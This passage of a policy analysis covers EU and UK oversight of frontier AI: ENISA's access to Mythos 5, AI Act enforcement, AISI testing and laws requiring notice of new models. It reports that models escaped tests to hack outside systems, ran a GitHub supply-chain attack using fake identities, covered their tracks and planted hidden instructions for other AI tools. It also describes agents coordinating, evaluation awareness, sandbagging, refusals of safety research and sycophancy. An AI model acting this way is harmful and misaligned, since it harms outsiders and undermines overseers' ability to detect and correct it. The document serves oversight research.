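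After a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving chosen organisations early access. Bloomberg reported the offer on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using Mythos. The two sides also still had to agree on terms. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that this was now the priority.

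According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the agreement on ENISA's access came in early June, shortly before the American export order. That order accounts for less than three weeks of the delay.

The ten weeks after the Americans lifted it are harder to explain. Anthropic declined to comment to Techzine. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke only of "constructive engagement" with the company. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. A European agency's ability to test a model therefore depended on which terms each company would accept, and how soon.

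The new powers could have shortened only the end of the wait, because they did not exist until 2 August. ENISA was still waiting more than five weeks later, although the Commission by then had a legal route to the model. The Commission had said it would seek access if necessary, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the eventual deal as voluntary, and it followed an intervention by members of parliament. (The power to require access is in Article 92 of the Act. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the access to Article 55, which lists developers' duties.) A formal request in August would have set a deadline backed by a fine, and might have saved several weeks.

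Even if the powers had started earlier, they would have made little difference in June. Anthropic would have faced a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it, and would almost certainly have obeyed its own government. A legal right to test a foreign company's model is of little use if that company's government won't let it comply.

Article 92 gives the Commission and its experts access to a model only so that they can evaluate it. Project Glasswing's members can use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Under Article 92, ENISA would still need Anthropic's agreement to use Mythos that way.

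On the day the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, the agency was testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, but ENISA did not have access to it.

### What the EU heard about, and when

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. According to 高, he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

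It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the EU sooner. The Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But it also generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the New York Times found that this made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in. Stan describes one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be a weaker defence.

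Such an exemption makes sense because laboratories could not report every experiment and regulators could not read all the reports. It makes much less sense when an experiment leads to a break-in on another company's servers. Legislators could close this gap in the law without settling any scientific question.

In OpenAI's next case, the company confirmed on 5 September that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported the episode in time.

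On 11 September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI had not told the public about the attack in the four months since.

In the week that ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that four of its own models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them was Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a software library like RubyGems, according to The Next Web. BDM describes this as an attempt. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent the summer waiting to test the model for this kind of dangerous behaviour.

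On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was lost among the spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

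A European reporting rule would have done little to help a police force in Philadelphia. The rule requires developers to report to the AI Office and national authorities, and it does not mention the people affected. A false tip that went into a spam folder would probably not count as a serious incident either. The bigger problem is that Anthropic itself took time to notice what its model had done, and even a large fine cannot make a developer report an event it has not detected.

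### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks made them sound less serious than they were. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to test for serious risks and report incidents. According to Regnier, part of the requests concerned safety and security, and another part concerned copyright and transparency.

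The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen, who cites a report by Agence Europe. The Commission has not revealed whether OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both already talking to it, received one. Informal talks can be quicker and more candid than an exchange between lawyers, but a formal request comes with a deadline and a written warning about fines. If the frontier developers received none, the companies whose models carry the greatest risks were under less formal pressure to answer than their smaller rivals.

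The Commission became sterner after the September incidents. On 11 September Regnier told developers to fix their problems and said that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By mid-October it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

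As far as public reporting shows, by early December the Commission had not fined anyone, recalled a model or compelled access to one, so its powers had not yet been tested against a company that resists. This does not show that the powers are useless, because four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court.

### Knowing what to ask

A right to information helps most when officials know what to ask about. When the AI Office wrote its first requests in August, it could have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, because the company had confirmed it a month earlier. The office was unlikely to ask about a wiki in Graz or an attack on RubyGems, since neither became widely known until September.

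Officials can get around some of this by asking broad questions. They could require a developer to list every time in the past year that one of its models acted on an outside system without permission. They would not need to have heard of RubyGems, and a company that knowingly left it out would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. This is better than waiting for a blog post, but it works less well for events that the company has missed, as in Philadelphia, or does not think the question covers.

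In practice, developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code names the stages at which they must disclose something, but largely leaves developers to decide what is relevant. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) argues that many of their choices look technical but are judgements about which mistakes to risk.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted the model's refusals of dangerous tasks in capability tests as successes, assuming that the model could do the tasks but would not. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for a model that behaved identically. An official who compared the two scores without asking how each company treated refusals would be misled, even though both scores were accurate.

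Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why. The office could compare their answers and challenge unusual ones, but it would not tell developers what to decide. This seems worth doing, and it would cost little compared with a programme of testing. The weakness is that the list would begin with choices developers have already revealed, since Martino Lena suggests that a first version could draw on public documents.

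The AI Office needs insiders to tell it about problems it does not know to look for. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, through which employees who know where the problems are can tell officials what to ask. It also takes complaints from companies that build products on other developers' models. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories, where officials could learn of things that no outsider would have thought to ask about. These officials would need enough expertise to recognise problems when they saw them, and there are few such people to spare. Placing two in each of five laboratories would take more than a quarter of the unit's current staff.

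## The United Kingdom: what a well-funded government tester can find out

The British government has the skilled testers and the money that the European Commission lacks, but none of the Commission's legal powers. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, tests frontier models only when their developers agree. In July 2026 AISI's staff discovered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of their tests. The investigation that followed shows how much well-equipped outsiders can learn about a model, and where they have to rely on the company.

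### A tester without powers

AISI receives roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press's comparison with its American counterpart, CAISI. The October 2026 budget added another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government, although it pays less than the private sector, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Safety non-profits in other countries use the testing software that the institute's staff wrote.

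No company has to give AISI access to its models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI's view of a risk differs from its own. If AISI gets a bad result, it can tell the developer, brief ministers and publish the result, but it cannot delay a release or order a fix.

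In mid-October the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament and is mainly about protecting essential services from hackers. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise them for refusing. It would reach developers indirectly, because a developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

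The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the government promised to pass it (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government's summary of the bill covered rules for data centres and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but not the proposed powers to test models. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

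Smith objects to the clause because Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the US. The risk is real, but the UK had no law on testing frontier models when those delays occurred, so at least some of them had other causes.

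British testers may now need the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the developer. The US directive of June 2026 barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a ban that as written included British officials. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

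### What a score can prove

AISI has compared how well open-weight and closed models can hack. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese models with public weights, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate roughly when anyone will be able to download a model with today's most worrying hacking abilities.

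It is harder to say how good any of these models is at hacking in absolute terms. When a model breaks into a simulated network, the tester knows it has that ability. The tester learns much less from a failure, because the model may lack the skill or may only have needed more time, another tool or a better prompt. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with the best possible prompts, tools and effort. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the model's full ability. Testers see part of it when they change the set-up and the score rises, as CAISI did when GLM-5.2's mathematics score improved with a prompt that its developer recommended. A mediocre set-up can still allow a fair comparison between models if it lowers all their scores equally,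 but the comparison will mislead if the tester knows one model's quirks better than another's.

AISI tries to narrow this gap by running each challenge many times. As a trusted partner, it can also have developers switch off their protections against hacking. Until last summer, it gave models open internet access during hacking tests, because a human attacker would have it.

### The July 2026 test

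In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a task such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one run, Mythos 5 tried to get into the simulated network through a real public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious change to the code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target is expected to use. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding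 tools.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

Across all 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used them.

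This went on from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it happened, so it noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to do so and still broke the rules. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

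Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs, out of Mythos 5's 43, in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. What a tester finds depends partly on how many runs it does. A tester who did only one of those 43 runs, picked at random, would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions. With ten runs, that chance would have fallen to about 7%. But the worst attack occurred in only one run, and a tester who did ten would still have had a 77% chance of missing it.

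Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). In August the company had told Axios that the incident called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic had the same problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the four badly configured tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. An outside partner had built all four, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only while gathering transcripts to send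 to the outside evaluator METR. A second scan, of 481 million transcripts, turned up nothing else as serious.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from its old tests for similar behaviour. AISI now gives a model internet access only for a specific reason, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These changes were overdue, but tighter restrictions make a range less like the real internet, which makes it easier for a model to notice that it is being tested.

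### Replaying the attack

AISI (2026) published a second investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment. AISI examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it really believed that person was part of the simulation. During the July run, the model had called the people it targeted "personas".

The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), explains how the researchers tested this. When an agent fills its working memory during a long task, software replaces the older material with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Then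 they let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet even after all 16 had given it evidence that a real person would be hurt, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 replays.

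These results suggest that asking a model how it will behave would be a poor way for a regulator to find out. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the result depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

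Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached the conclusions that allowed it to finish the job. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, even though many human programmers use Claude. The researchers listed 15 such bad arguments, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model the researchers tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors.

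This also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's monitoring system reviews transcripts afterwards, and in one of the company's own incidents it would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's explanations made its actions look acceptable.

The researchers then built a wider evaluation to find out whether the July event was a one-off. They generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They could read the models' full step-by-step reasoning, and the developers' protections against hacking were turned off.

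| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
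| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack off limits, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well go ahead where an attack was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably also too low, because it often ran out of working memory before the end. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the rates would apply to other work.

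### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can distort these figures in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would in real life if it treats its surroundings as fake and the attack as harmless, or it may behave better than usual if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

The first problem was worst with GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol stated this in 24% of runs, and every other model in fewer than 10%. This makes it hard to know how GPT-6 Astra would have behaved on the real internet, so the researchers left it out of their replays of the July attack. They still count its 32% as evidence of a problem, because the model was breaking its instructions whether or not the victims existed. They advise other testers to do the same, and the July incident supports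 that advice, because Mythos 5 also said then that its targets were simulated when they were real.

The second problem is that the most encouraging numbers in the table may mean either that newer models have learned to behave better or that they have learned to recognise when they are being tested. The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released less than three months later. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often on both measures.

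Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says it cannot confidently credit better training. It seems to be reading its data correctly, because the two explanations predict the same scores. A government could not find out whether Mythos 5.1 was safer than Mythos 5 by spending more money to run this evaluation again.

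A model might also hide its ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, AISI tested for a similar behaviour, sabotage of safety research, by having three Anthropic models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. One was an early version of Opus 4.5 that had not yet been released. AISI found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but this model and another of the three, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do safety research.

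A tester can see when a refusal lowers a model's score, but a model that quietly did poor work would look the same as one that lacked the skill. AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance than to test what it can do, and describes the methods for the first kind of test as still at an early stage.

### What AISI still needs from developers

The British government has the money and skill to check what a model does, so it no longer has to take a developer's word for it. AISI discovered the July attack itself, worked out much of how it happened, and declined to endorse the more flattering explanation of why newer models score better. Few outsiders could have done this, but every stage depended on access that companies had chosen to give, including to the models' full reasoning and to versions with their protections removed.

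Despite that access, AISI did not make the most important finding before release. It had helped to attack Fable 5's protections in the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project almost seven weeks after the launch, and by the time AISI published its explanation in October, Anthropic had replaced the model. A legal right to test earlier would have helped only if the testers had thought to look for this behaviour, and in July they found it by accident.

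AISI was able to publish results that made Anthropic's model look worse than any other it tested, along with passages from the model's private reasoning. The two organisations had agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw edited versions. This was a better outcome than METR got from its October review of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, complained to the Prime Minister about Anthropic's redaction of an evaluator's evidence (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI will still need Anthropic's permission to test the company's next model, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful.

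The wider government also has reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not for AISI, but AISI tests both companies' models.

AISI depends most on AI companies for information about what happens inside them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training taught Mythos 5 to put finishing its task first, but they could not establish this without training details that Anthropic holds.

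Testing a finished model also reveals little about the larger question of how much of the work on the next model is already done by AI. On 29 November AISI warned the Prime Minister in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. It described how far this would go as "highly uncertain". The day before the letter arrived, Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research.

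## Models released or used without notice

Burnham had to ask the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research because no British law obliges them to tell the government. Even where such laws exist, people can be using a new capability before a regulator hears of it. A developer can release a model before publishing the safety report it promised, let people try a model under a false name, or change one that millions already use. It can also use a new model inside the company without releasing it.

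### Release before the safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Google published the card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it gave little detail on tests for dangerous capabilities.

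Google was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate and to be open about how they did so (Belfield, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, 2025). In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report, so the accusation was hard to prove or refute.

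OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This left OpenAI to decide which of its models needed a report, though its description of GPT-4.1 may have been fair.

Officials could have tested either model on the day it came out, but they lacked the developer's results and had no public report to help them decide what to test first.

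### Previews under a false name

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site. Its name suggested a weak OpenAI model from 2019, but its answers were as good as those of the best models available. Two more models with similar names appeared in early May. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, its staff confirmed that one of them had been the new model.

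More than a week before GPT-4.1 launched, an early version also appeared under the alias "Quasar Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to access many companies' models.

Developers have reasonable motives for hiding a model's name. People may vote for a famous brand regardless of its answers, so hiding the name makes the comparison fairer. It also makes it harder for rivals to tell who made the model. An official who came across such a model could see what it did but would not know who had made it or whom to ask about its safety tests. Developers could easily fix this by giving regulators the code name in confidence, without affecting the vote.

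### Changes to a model already in use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Altman had mentioned it in a short social media post. The company's routine tests had gone well, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

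A regulator would have learned very little from advance notice, because OpenAI then saw the update as a modest improvement and would have described it that way. The testers' doubts would have been more useful. This update changed the model's manner more than its abilities, but a developer can also make a model more capable without changing its name, and a government that had tested the earlier version would have no reason to test the new one.

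### Use inside the company

Developers usually keep a model in-house for months before releasing it, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. Developers use some of this time for safety tests. They also have a commercial reason to keep a model to themselves if it speeds up their research, because selling access would help their rivals catch up. This reason grows stronger as models get better at research.

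Internal use of a model can directly affect outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Internal use can also reveal information that matters to the public. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, which they disclosed in December 2026.

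In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The flaws do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The public first heard of the flaws on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

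In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to improve attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. An official who read this could have guessed that a stronger model would eventually find an attack that did, but not which algorithm it would affect, when it would be found, or at which company.

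The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses, since breaking codes is part of its job. Only people with classified access know whether it did, as the security expert Soghoian points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Even if it did, it needed the companies to tell it that their models could now find the same flaws. A weakness known only to the NSA is much less urgent than one that two private companies have found separately within months.

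Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Whitehouse as calling the discovery "new" and "valid". When reporters asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". AISI tests both companies' models, but Whitehouse did not say that this testing had led to the warning. A government without close intelligence ties to Washington may have had to rely on the press to learn of the discovery.

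Once the companies had reported the flaws, the NSA could check them more easily than most regulators can check what a developer tells them about a model. A mathematician who knows where a weakness is can check it without the model that found it. Even so, the agencies wrote that they had consulted the companies before concluding that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

The companies say they reported the flaws "promptly", but they have not published the dates, so outsiders cannot check. Anthropic put its AI-powered cryptography work on hold in October at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The government therefore seems to have known something was wrong at least a month before the public did.

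Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak algorithms before attackers find them, but it also caused a lot of confusion. Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the newer, post-quantum cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was and that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Matishak and Martin note in *Feds* (2026) that NSA guidance issued with the warning listed several algorithms to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them. Outside experts had to study the list for clues.

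### What the law requires

The table compares the main duties to give notice of a new model in the European Union, California, New York and China.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model meets the threshold for systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or learns that it will | European Commission | Unclear if the model never goes on sale |
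| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Before release or at the same time | The public, through the developer's website | Yes, through separate risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Release of a frontier model | At release | The public, through the developer's website | Appears similar to California |
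| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | A public service in China that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before public launch, in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China | No |

The EU has the earliest deadline. Developers book their computing power well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, and the two-week deadline can pass while the model is still being trained. The Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model exists or soon will, but doesn't learn what the model can do.

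The Act's requirements are less clear if the developer keeps the model to itself. The Act mainly governs models on the EU market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it can be cited both for and against applying the Act to models kept in-house.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report about a model on their websites before or when they deploy it, according to Public.law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. In the EU, by contrast, developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). California officials may therefore first learn of a model when the public does.

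SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses a model before using it extensively inside the company, including the risk that the model might get around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets itself (Mayer Brown, 2025). An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but under the final version the state receives only summaries and keeps them confidential.

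New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Its main addition is faster incident reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Incident reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law.

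China is the only one of the four that makes developers file with a regulator and wait before they launch a service to the public. The developer tests the model and submits the results, but the tests mostly check whether it produces content that the state forbids. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal models.

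These laws would have covered some of the earlier cases. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above California's compute threshold, Google could not now release it to the public three weeks before publishing a report, even if it called the release experimental. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, a small sum for a company of Google's size. The law would probably still allow a preview under a false name, because giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

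The rules probably would not have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o either, since a developer could argue that an update it considers subtle is not a substantial modification. In the EU, a model that its developer trains further generally still counts as the same model and does not require a new notification.

California's compute threshold may also be too high. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that these models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, unless the state counts compute differently. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's.

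None of the four laws clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Under California's law, several kinds of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm, and finding a flaw during a test harms no one. If the companies had judged the flaws to be a catastrophic risk from internal use, a summary could have taken up to three months to reach California's emergency office. The American 30-day access window would not have guaranteed notice either, because participation is voluntary for developers.

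### Notice before and during training

Belfield argues that developers should tell governments about a large training run before it starts. They would give the expected dates, compute and capabilities, describe the data and security measures, and state which teams will test the model and how long they will have. A 2023 US executive order set a similar requirement for developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

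With this information, a small team of government testers would know when training will end, so it could keep people free and prepare tests in advance. Officials could also check the parts of a notice against one another. Compute, data, training time and performance are related in fairly regular ways, so officials would have reason to question a developer that reported an enormous run but predicted a mediocre model. This check would not catch a developer that had falsified every figure consistently, but it would make a false report harder to write.

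Giving the notice in confidence would largely address developers' worry about competitors. Belfield points out that the paperwork would not be a serious burden either, because a company about to spend heavily on training already has most of the information.

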